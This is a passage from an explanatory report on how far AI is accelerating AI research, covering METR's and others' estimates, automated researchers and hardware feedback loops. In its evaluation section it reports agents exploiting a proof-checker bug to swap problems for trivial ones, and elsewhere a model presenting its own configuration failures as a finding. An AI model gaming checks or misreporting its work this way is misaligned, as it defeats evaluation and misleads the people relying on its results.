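| 0.33 | 16-fold | 27-fold |

Cotra uses equal weights and a slightly wider range for software, which gives a labour gain of about 4- to 9-fold. She then raises it to roughly 10-fold, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner and each new one takes more work. A tenfold gain means that every researcher does everything, including thinking, reading and typing, ten times as fast, which helps much more than having ten times as many researchers. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold from internal models. The agreement between these figures is less impressive than it looks, because a different but defensible weight on labour would have doubled Cotra's estimate.

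### Experimental compute and other explanations

METR ruled out training compute, but that is only part of what Anthropic buys. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

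software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Suppose AI triples effective labour and Anthropic triples experimental compute, both relative to their old trends. The extra labour alone would make software progress 1.83 times as fast, and the extra compute would multiply that by 1.64, making progress three times as fast overall. If compute stayed on its old trend, AI would have to make researchers about seven times as productive, rather than three, to get the same speedup.

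Tadepalli divides the credit in proportion to the exponents. This attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI (55% of METR's 80%), 36% to experimental compute and the remaining 20% to other causes. Some of METR's interviews support him. One researcher described being limited by ideas and compute, but no longer by code.

Tadepalli has no figures for how much Anthropic's experimental compute grew, so he infers the growth from what a sensible company would do, which weakens his estimate. He also assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same. Extra chips for research have to be bought or diverted from training and serving customers. If the cost of each extra unit rises quickly, Anthropic would add less compute and AI would deserve more of the credit. He calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute.

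This disagreement is partly about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic expanded experimental compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then without AI it would have had neither the extra compute nor the extra productivity, and METR's 80% is reasonable. But if regulators capped experimental compute and left AI use alone, progress would still slow considerably, and Tadepalli's split describes that case better.

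New training methods could also explain some of the change. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist compares individual companies' trends on the ordinary Epoch index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did not speed up then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which were too weak at the time. Anthropic may have had the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

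This would fit METR's lower figure for the whole industry, because OpenAI's fast progress was already part of the earlier trend. It also fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. METR's claim about the current pace is harder to test from outside. Another year of fast progress at Anthropic wouldn't settle it, since OpenAI also kept its faster pace after its own jump. A second acceleration at Anthropic would be much harder to explain as the late arrival of reinforcement learning.

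An increase in model size could also explain the jump in scores with Claude Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump, cites leaked information that the model belongs to a new tier, larger and more capable than Opus. If Anthropic used more compute for this model than its usual trend would predict, progress could slow again with later models. METR's data on training compute suggest that size wasn't the main cause, but a one-off increase could still have contributed.

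### How much work the companies give to AI

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures that show how quickly they are handing work to AI. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies report how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collect the main results:

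- Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.
- AI did at least large chunks of the job, under close human direction, in more than 90% of that work.
- Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of November.
- About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August.
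- OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour in November.

The share of its research compute that OpenAI used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it can't keep growing at that rate for long.

These all measure what goes into research. An agent workday is useful only if the agent does something worthwhile with it, and Claude can lead many small projects while people lead the few that matter most. Doing 26% of the work is also not the same as making research 26% faster. If AI did a quarter of a project's work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would finish 1.33 times as fast. The result would be different if people did their part at the same time as the AI, or if the AI did work that nobody would otherwise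 have done.

Waiting for people can also slow the agents down. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. If nothing else changed, an infinitely fast model would make those sessions only 1.25 times as fast, while removing the waits would make them five times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues expect these delays to push companies to hand review and decisions to AI as well. People still set the main research directions and approve major steps such as releases.

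### From code to research progress

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In *When AI builds itself*, the company says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. AI might write longer code for the same job, or reviewers might become less careful. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Anthropic counts only merged code, which leaves out rejected changes, but a company can lower its standard for merging.

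Eight times the code would still be strong evidence of a speed-up if its quality had held up. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic models it implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Other people at METR disagree. A simplified calculation gives an idea of the reasoning. Suppose research output is a Cobb-Douglas combination of coding and everything else, and researchers divide their time as before:

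| Weight on coding | Gain in output from 8 times the code |
|---|---|
| One-fifth | 1.5-fold |
| One-third | 2-fold |
| One-half | 2.8-fold |

The result depends on how important coding is, and it holds only if the extra code is as useful as the old code. When code takes almost no effort to produce, researchers will write plenty that wasn't worth the effort before, such as a better chart or a test of an unlikely idea.

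A researcher who produces more doesn't speed up the company's progress by the same amount either, because of limited compute, duplicated work and diminishing returns, as discussed earlier. Cotra estimates that roughly a tenfold gain in labour corresponds to a doubling of overall progress. The same company can therefore write eight times as much code, be four times as productive and progress twice as fast.

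It is often unclear which of these quantities a survey measures. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research suggests a precise definition. AI gives a fourfold gain if Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI and staff who could do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. In April 2026, Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely. An engineer who now finishes most coding tasks in a quarter of the time might sincerely report a fourfold gain, even if the gain is far smaller by this definition.

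### Self-reported and measured speed-ups

People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence of AI's effect in 2026. But the error in the developers' estimates is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds them up.

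Averages can also mislead. *wunan's Shortform* discusses an Anthropic system card in which heavy users of AI reported gains with a median of 2-fold but a mean above 3-fold. A few very high estimates can produce such a gap. The people who gave them may have found much better ways to work with AI, or they may have misjudged their gains more than their colleagues did.

METR raised these problems when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report from February 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, partly because of a survey of its staff. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate. It criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative answer. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility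 that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

By August, the dispute was about how close AI had come to doubling the speed of research at Anthropic. In the public version of that month's risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed the public better.

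The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at that level. The company meets it if capabilities advance, or are expected to advance, twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 15 models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed their early-warning threshold. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already met.

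Because self-reports are so unreliable, METR has looked for evidence in records of the work itself, taking three different approaches in *Notes*, its series of shorter studies. In February 2026, Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on their productivity gains. In April, METR sorted improvements to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, by whether people or AI agents made them. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush tracked the number of public discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms over time to see whether language models had raised the rate.

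Discovery rates measure results, so nobody has to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. But they don't show by themselves why discoveries increased. If people report more software flaws, AI may have found them, or more people may have been looking. Public records also omit most of what AI companies discover about training, because the companies keep it secret. The speedrun is better for attribution because each improvement has a known author, but it uses a small model and cheap experiments. AI may help less when a single experiment costs millions of dollars.

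### Naam's sceptical case

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published less than six weeks before METR's assessment, Naam (2026) argued that the evidence did not point to a runaway loop. He expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, but estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself (the threshold discussed in the previous section).

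Naam argues mainly from diminishing returns. Companies report spectacular figures for AI use, but much of the gain disappears at each step between using AI and producing better models. Developers also need exponentially more resources to keep up a steady pace, and ideas get harder to find, so they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam sees no sign of an acceleration. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he could be doing the same, and that the field needs better data.

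METR's assessment counts against the last of these claims, at least at Anthropic. The 95% interval for its main estimate starts at 1.5, well above the 1 that would mean no change. Naam did not have the internal models' scores, and Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in pace. Other informed people were surprised too, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The evidence against Naam is weaker for the industry as a whole, because the estimate there is only 1.4.

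The argument about diminishing returns is much stronger. If Cotra is right, Anthropic needed something like a tenfold gain in labour to double its progress, so much of the labour gain did not turn into progress. If Tadepalli is right, the labour gain was smaller, but Anthropic had to add a lot of compute to benefit from it. Neither account shows that the acceleration would continue if Anthropic stopped hiring people and buying chips.

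METR's results therefore weaken the case for Naam's estimate of the loop's strength without refuting it. He based the estimate on data that showed no acceleration, but AI now appears to affect research at Anthropic more than those data implied. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though the public can't check its analysis because Anthropic redacted it.

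### Data that would separate the causes

Eight months before METR's assessment, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Several of them bear directly on the disagreements about Anthropic:

| Metric | How it would help |
|---|---|
| Distribution of compute | Shows whether experimental compute rose along with AI use, as Tadepalli assumes |
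| Capital share of research spending | Shows whether spending is shifting from staff to compute, including the compute that runs AI |
| Number of researchers | Separates gains from AI from gains due to hiring |
| How researchers spend their time | Shows which tasks AI has taken over and which still hold up the work |
| Trials that compare people with and without AI | Measures the gain without relying on anyone's opinion |

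Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider headcount, compute and capital share relatively easy for companies to track, while trials take much more effort. They stress that no single metric is reliable and that several should be used together. A rise in capital share, for instance, could mean that AI was replacing researchers or only that chips had become more expensive. Figures on headcount and compute use would help to distinguish the two. Because some of this information is commercially sensitive, they suggest that companies could give it confidentially to auditors or governments, which might publish industry-wide totals.

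The compute figures would be the most useful addition to METR's public findings. If Anthropic's experimental compute stayed near its old trend after October 2025, Tadepalli's explanation would fail and the labour gain would have to be large. If compute rose several times above trend, a much smaller labour gain would be enough. Testing nostalgebraist's explanation would also require Anthropic to disclose when it scaled up reinforcement learning and how much of each model's improvement came from it.

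Accounting data still can't show what would have happened without AI. For that, a company could combine the two kinds of trial discussed earlier, varying both the compute and the AI model that each team gets. Suppose better AI multiplies some teams' effective labour by ten, other teams get ten times the usual compute, and a third group gets both. The predictions for research output differ clearly:

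| What the teams receive | Greenblatt's formula | Strong complements (σ = 0.5, equal weights) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the labour | 3.5-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 10 times the compute | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Both | 10-fold | 10-fold |

A company could approximate the difference in labour by restricting some teams to an AI model from early 2025. The more AI helps, the further those teams would fall behind during the experiment.

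## Whether automated researchers can find a new paradigm

Scaling might fall short of superintelligence and still lead to it indirectly. If more compute and modest improvements to today's methods produce AI systems that are good at AI research, those systems could look for whatever learning method is missing. Genewein and colleagues make a similar argument that even if large pretrained networks can't reach human-level AI, systems below that level may still speed up the search for something better.

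The argument has four premises:

- Scaling produces competent AI researchers before it runs out.
- These researchers can invent a new learning method as well as tune the present one.
- They can tell that the new method is better.
- They find it much sooner than people would.

The first premise may be circular. Current models don't keep learning after they are deployed, and they still struggle to make good decisions in interactive environments. A researcher needs both abilities for a project that lasts months. If only a new paradigm can supply them, scaling will never produce the automated researchers that are supposed to find that paradigm.

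The relay therefore works only if AI research requires less than general human-level ability, which is plausible. Chan and colleagues think companies may automate AI research before most other work because it is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success. They report tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI could do research projects that take months.

How well AI does research today depends on the kind of research. It is very good at optimising a known method, has a mixed record at combining known ideas, and has not yet proposed a learning method that replaced the current one.

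### Optimising a known recipe

In this kind of research, people choose the goal and a program scores every attempt. Dubach reports in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that AlphaEvolve sped up part of the architecture of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut training time by 1%, and that it recovered 0.7% of Google's total compute. A 23% speedup shortens that part's running time by about 19%, so a 1% cut in training time implies that the part took only about 5% of the total.

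Agents can search for better training recipes in the same way. In Autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, an agent repeatedly changes the training code of a small Transformer and checks the result of a short run. Dubach reports that Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, left an automated search running overnight. It ran 37 experiments, improved the validation score by 19% and produced a model with 0.8 billion parameters that beat one with 1.6 billion. This is one anecdote, and a badly tuned starting point would have left much room for improvement. A survey of such experiments, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), notes that agents searching over training configurations beat a human baseline on the more competitive NanoGPT speedrun.

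*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compared agents with people directly. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train a model out of ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and used the benchmark scores to improve its next attempt. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimized for and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, and starting the agents from human ideas didn't help. But the researchers had at most eight hours each, and the comparison used the agents' best methods.

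Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to automate AI research from end to end. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) thinks a model could train its own successor within a year or two, at least as a proof of concept away from the frontier. That would be a milestone for automation, but it wouldn't show that AI can find a new paradigm, because the model could do it with existing methods.

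### Growth spurts

If AI could only optimise parts of the recipe, progress might accelerate for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes that training needs, whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, so 1/A is the compute needed for a given result. The two terms on the right are the compute each process uses. AI improves A₂, while A₁ stays fixed. If both start at 2, each process uses half a unit of compute and A is 1. When A₂ rises tenfold to 20, the total falls to 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so A rises to only 1.82. A can never pass 2, however high A₂ goes, because the first process still uses half a unit.

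The feedback weakens long before A reaches that limit. A 1% rise in A₂ raises A by *p* percent, where

p = A₁ ÷ (A₁ + A₂)

At the start *p* is 0.5, and after the tenfold improvement it is 0.09. AI research then gets far less help from each further gain in A₂. With this formula for A, the condition for overall efficiency to keep accelerating without outside help is

a + s × p − (1 − p) > 1

Here *a* is the percentage change in the rate of improvement of A₂ when A₂ itself is 1% higher. The loop strength, *s*, is the percentage by which research on A₂ speeds up when overall efficiency rises by 1%. The term (1 − p) accounts for the fall in *p* as A₂ improves. If *a* is 0.7, the loop has to become much stronger just to keep going:

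| Improvement in A₂ | Overall efficiency | p | Loop strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.9 |
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 0.09 | 13 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 0.01 | 130 |

The formula suits processes that use separate compute, such as pretraining and reinforcement learning. It is less suited to a learning method and the code that runs it, because improvements to the two multiply. If the code becomes twice as fast and a new method needs a tenth of the compute, the combined gain is 20-fold. Slow progress on the method doesn't reduce the benefit of faster code, although the code will reach its own limit.

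A growth spurt stalls unless AI becomes good enough along the way to improve the neglected part too. The relay argument depends on AI becoming that good. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and less with architectures, which are harder to check. A new paradigm would probably be even harder to check.

### Combining known ideas

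The best argument for optimism is that many advances in AI combined old ideas in new ways. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research resembles the mathematics AI already does well. In autumn 2026, an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel attributes such results to AI's great persistence and superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and thinks AI research has plenty of easy gains left for a researcher with those strengths.

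His main example is the Transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, told him that people could have invented it two years earlier. Before 2017, many researchers had identified attention, which lets a network draw directly on distant parts of a text, as a way to train in parallel and carry information across long sequences. Another important part, residual connections, owed a lot to computer vision. An automated researcher that had read everything and tried thousands of combinations might have put the parts together sooner. It could also have seen that the result was good, since even in Gundlach and colleagues' tiny models the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer.

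This example relies on hindsight, because we now know which parts to combine, whereas a researcher in 2015 had to choose from everything in the literature. Suppose a new design combines 5 of 50 known components. There are about 2.1 million ways to pick them, and if each test takes one GPU-hour, 200,000 GPUs could try them all in 11 hours. If the design combines 10 of 200 components, there are about 2 × 10^16 possibilities, and the same GPUs would need almost 13 million years. Finding a design among that many possibilities requires very good guesses about where to look.

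Epoch AI has tested whether agents can make such guesses. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to find a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper they had never seen. In that technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents could propose any method, but the best achieved only 15% of the human technique's performance gain, after spending thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. So far the test covers a single innovation, which may have been unusually hard to match. But that innovation added to the present paradigm, and a replacement for the paradigm would presumably be harder to find.

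### Research taste

Research taste is the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Coming up with ideas seems easier for AI than judging them. In a 2024 experiment by Chenglei Si and others, natural language processing researchers rated anonymous project proposals from AI as more novel than those from people, but less feasible. They judged only the proposals, so the ratings don't show which projects would have worked.

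Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU credits. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

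A lack of originality was not the main problem. One paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality, and the agents first proposed directions much like those the human authors had taken. The agents then dismissed those directions after testing them on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

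Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it had models do its own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that models suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into usable experiments. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. In the November round of tests, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important results.

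Acceptance by reviewers is weaker evidence in the other direction. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system called the AI Scientist. One of its three papers passed the first round of review at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions. If each paper had an independent 70% chance of passing, at least one would pass 97% of the time.

Some of these weaknesses may be easy to reduce. Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, found that separate runs of one agent on the same task often got stuck at very different scores, and that much more compute didn't close the gaps. Each run seemed to stay within one family of solutions, which he calls an idea basin. To counter this, he periodically splits the agent into several copies. Each copy keeps the files produced so far but starts with an empty conversation, and after a fixed period the agent continues from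 the copy with the best score. Across 13 long tasks, this beat a single run by 66% and the best of several independent runs by 44%, using the same compute. An agent's apparent lack of imagination can therefore be partly an effect of its conversation history.

AI may also be better at judging ideas than its performance on whole projects suggests. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems sometimes predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will succeed. A company could use one system to generate thousands of ideas and another to choose among them. This would help most with ideas similar to those researchers have already tried, because a predictor has few past results to learn from when a method is truly new.

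### New questions and new concepts

A new paradigm may require a new question, and there is little evidence that AI can find good ones. Ord points out in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that a single line of a journal has room for more different mathematical statements than the observable universe has particles. If a machine needed only a microsecond to prove each true statement, it would still almost never find an interesting one by chance. AI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, but mathematicians had posed the question.

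Finding the right question can be much of the work. Ord calculates that if a theorem takes 100 bits of information to state, the question of whether it is true already contains 99 of them. He considers inventing new fields even more important. The basic ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry needed no advanced mathematics, and someone could have explained them to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for about two thousand years. Ord doesn't claim that AI is incapable of such work, but there is no good benchmark for asking questions, and therefore no good reward for training a model to ask them.

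Patel replies that a long list of settled conjectures is of limited value to mathematicians because they want understanding, whereas AI companies mostly want whatever makes models better. He adds that progress in deep learning has needed little new theory.

His reply is strongest for questions people have already asked. Researchers know that they want models that keep learning, remember more and need less data, so an automated researcher could work on those problems without having to discover them first. But "make a model that keeps learning" is much vaguer than a conjecture, and deciding what would count as success takes some of the same judgment as asking a new question.

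Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, is more sceptical. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he expects AI to become superhuman at engineering for large GPU clusters within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments far easier but won't make the models "dramatically different in nature".

A deeper version of the same worry is what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human writing can't go beyond human concepts. Such systems can recombine ideas that people have already put into words, but they may be unable to form new basic concepts from raw observation. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a model trained on as much text as today's, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton, could work out general relativity without concepts such as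 calculus and electromagnetism. Patel suggests almost the same experiment, with text up to 1700, to measure progress towards better learning methods.

One of Genewein's co-authors, Alexander Lerchner, argues that computation can't discover new basic concepts without an experiencing agent to connect symbols to the physical world. This philosophical claim is contested, and the relay argument can hold even if Lerchner is right. If the next paradigm is a new combination of existing concepts, as the Transformer arguably was, AI could find it without discovering new basic concepts. Genewein and colleagues add that large groups of human-level systems might still become superintelligent together.

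If the barrier holds and superintelligence needs new concepts about the physical world, progress would slow to the speed of physical experiments. Faster thinking doesn't speed up a chemical reaction. Most experiments on learning algorithms need only computers, so this limit would restrict what a superintelligence could learn about the world more than it would slow the search for a new learning method.

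### The evaluation problem

An automated researcher also has to know when it has succeeded. There is a lack of fast, reliable measures of general ability, which Genewein and colleagues call the evaluation problem. AI systems that optimise hard against a fixed test soon reach its maximum score or start to exploit its flaws. In a case study they cite, agents at a simulated conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and many others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, which suggests that AI could help to catch cheating on such tests.

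The problem gets worse once AI systems surpass humans, because people can no longer supply better answers to compare with theirs. Developers could have AI systems write new tests for one another, but nobody knows how to design a practical set of such tests that measures general intelligence. Developers could also judge systems by the real scientific progress they make, which is harder to fake but provides slow and infrequent feedback.

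In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers the objection that choosing a good metric is most of the work by saying that several already exist. The loss on unseen text measures progress in pretraining. For other paradigms, he suggests measuring how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen, or how many open mathematics problems it solves. The video game test is the most promising for a new paradigm, because it measures how well a system learns, whatever method it uses.

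Agents can reject a better method even with a sound metric if they apply it too early. In the earlier example, the loss falls as C^(−0.05) with the old method and C^(−0.06) with the new one. Suppose the new method is badly tuned and needs ten times as much compute as the old one to reach the same loss in small tests. That factor shrinks in inverse proportion to the fifth root of compute, so the new method would catch up only after the developer scaled up 100,000-fold. An agent that kept only the method with the best score would discard the new one after the first small tests.

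The agent could avoid this mistake by comparing slopes. If it tested both methods over a 100-fold range of compute, it would see the disadvantage shrink from a factor of 10 to a factor of 4. These tests take more compute than a single comparison, and deciding which ideas with poor scores are worth testing further again requires research taste.

The evidence on whether AI systems can judge research results is mixed. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed studies for twelve weeks. They checked work reliably when they ran the code, but had few new ideas. About a third of the first laboratory's 62 agents openly corrected some of their own claims before publishing. However, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. Agents may be good at checking whether a number is right and still overrate their own work.

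### Narrow gains and broad ability

Automated researchers could succeed by the available measures without making AI more capable in general. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps AI find better algorithms, from broad capability, which determines how useful AI is in the economy. The software loop needs only narrow capability, so it could speed up while a lack of data held back broad capability.

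Whether broad capability accelerates depends on how much of it each gain in efficiency produces. In this example, efficiency doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third:

| Year | Doublings of efficiency | Broad gain per doubling | Broad gain that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 2 | 2% | About 4% |
| 3 | 4 | 1% | About 4% |

Algorithms improve faster and faster, but broad capability grows at a steady rate because each doubling contributes half as much as one did the year before. If the contribution fell more quickly, broad progress would slow even as algorithmic progress accelerated.

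Patel expects narrow research skill to produce broad gains because good learning methods are general. Researchers built the Transformer for translation, but it also worked for predicting text and generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and those models became useful in many other areas. Patel says GPT-6 still can't edit his videos but does nearly everything better than GPT-3.

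These examples show that a method found with a narrow test can be general. But they are the successes people remember, and researchers chose to develop them partly because they worked in more than one area. An agent that optimises a single score has no reason to prefer methods that also work elsewhere. Chen and colleagues' results are encouraging because their agents' best methods also worked on new tests and larger models, although the new tests measured the same kinds of bad behavior.

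A period of narrow progress is not a major obstacle for the relay argument. A system that was superhuman at AI research but poor at most other jobs could still find a method that learns from much less data. That method could then raise broad capability where the old one had stopped helping. But to choose it over other methods, the system would need tests of broad ability, which are the hardest tests to automate.

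### How long the search would take

Even capable automated researchers would have to wait for experiments, which would limit how much they could speed up the search. Suppose people without AI would need 20 years to find the missing method, with 15 years spent on thinking, coding and discussion and 5 on waiting for experiments that have to run one after another. If AI did the thinking, coding and discussion 100 times as fast, the search would take 5.15 years. If it also designed experiments well enough to halve the waiting, the search would take about 2.7 years, which is between seven and eight times as fast as people without AI.

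Running more copies would also help. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining the pace of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. A company could expand an AI workforce that much within hours by moving compute from other uses, while training people takes years. Extra copies of one model would probably widen the search to some extent rather than all pursue the same ideas, since Papailiopoulos's agents diverged even when they started from the same task.

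People might also keep supplying the central ideas. Suppose they did three of the 15 years of thinking at their usual speed, and AI did the other 12 years' work 100 times as fast. With five years of experiments, the search would take a little over eight years instead of 20. Scaling could therefore lead to a new paradigm much sooner, even if no AI system ever came up with one.

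## How chip research and revenue add to the software loop

Estimates of the software loop assume a fixed stock of chips. But more capable AI can also help design better chips, build more of them, and earn the money to buy them. These loops are slower than the software loop, yet they may keep progress accelerating if better software alone would not.

### Better chips and more chips

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two loops that run through hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. This research leads to better chips, which are used to train and run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and operate more chip factories (fabs), and do the mining and transport that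 the factories depend on.

Both loops have longer delays than the software loop, where training a new model takes about three months. A fab can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but the design has little effect until many of the chips have been made. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate from Nvidia's revenue growth that printing as many chips as already exist would take about a year. The delay may be a little shorter now, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, which means about two-thirds of the year-end total was added that year. Better printing machines take longer to have an effect because ASML has to build them and chipmakers have to install them.

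New fabs take the longest to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the total time for a leading-edge fab at four to five years. In four and a half years, the midpoint of that range, an AI developer could complete 18 consecutive three-month training runs.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill give rough odds that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself, and rough limits on how far it could go:

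| Loop | Main delay | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training models (months) | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | Updating fabs and printing chips (many months) | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | Building fabs (years) | 80% | 10^5 |

The odds assume that AI has fully automated the work, and they ignore regulation and conflict. In chip technology, each doubling of research inputs has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Consistent with this, the number of chip researchers has grown 18-fold since the 1970s, or about four doublings, while chip performance doubled 20 times, once every two years for four decades. AI researchers would probably get a smaller return, because they would add thinking but not laboratories or equipment, and because returns fall as chips approach physical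 limits.

The argument for chip production is simpler. Doubling the inputs doubles the output, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and improving the robots' design raises output further. Scarce raw materials would reduce these gains, but innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past.

The limits in the last column are far above current levels. Present chip technology could probably improve about 100-fold, and the full millionfold gain would require chips near Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing needs to erase a bit. The limit on production assumes energy captured on Earth. Capturing all the Sun's output from space would allow another billionfold increase.

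### Three types of intelligence explosion

AI will probably automate software research first, because AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the training data they need. Chip researchers work outside these companies, pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship, and have to test many ideas physically. AlphaEvolve has already improved circuit designs, but a program can check a circuit much more easily than a new manufacturing process. Chip production also needs advanced robotics, so it would probably be automated last.

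Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill use this order to distinguish three types of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only the software loop. An AI-technology explosion also needs the chip technology loop, and a full-stack explosion needs chip production as well. They put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% for software alone, 75% with chip technology added, and 90% with all three loops.

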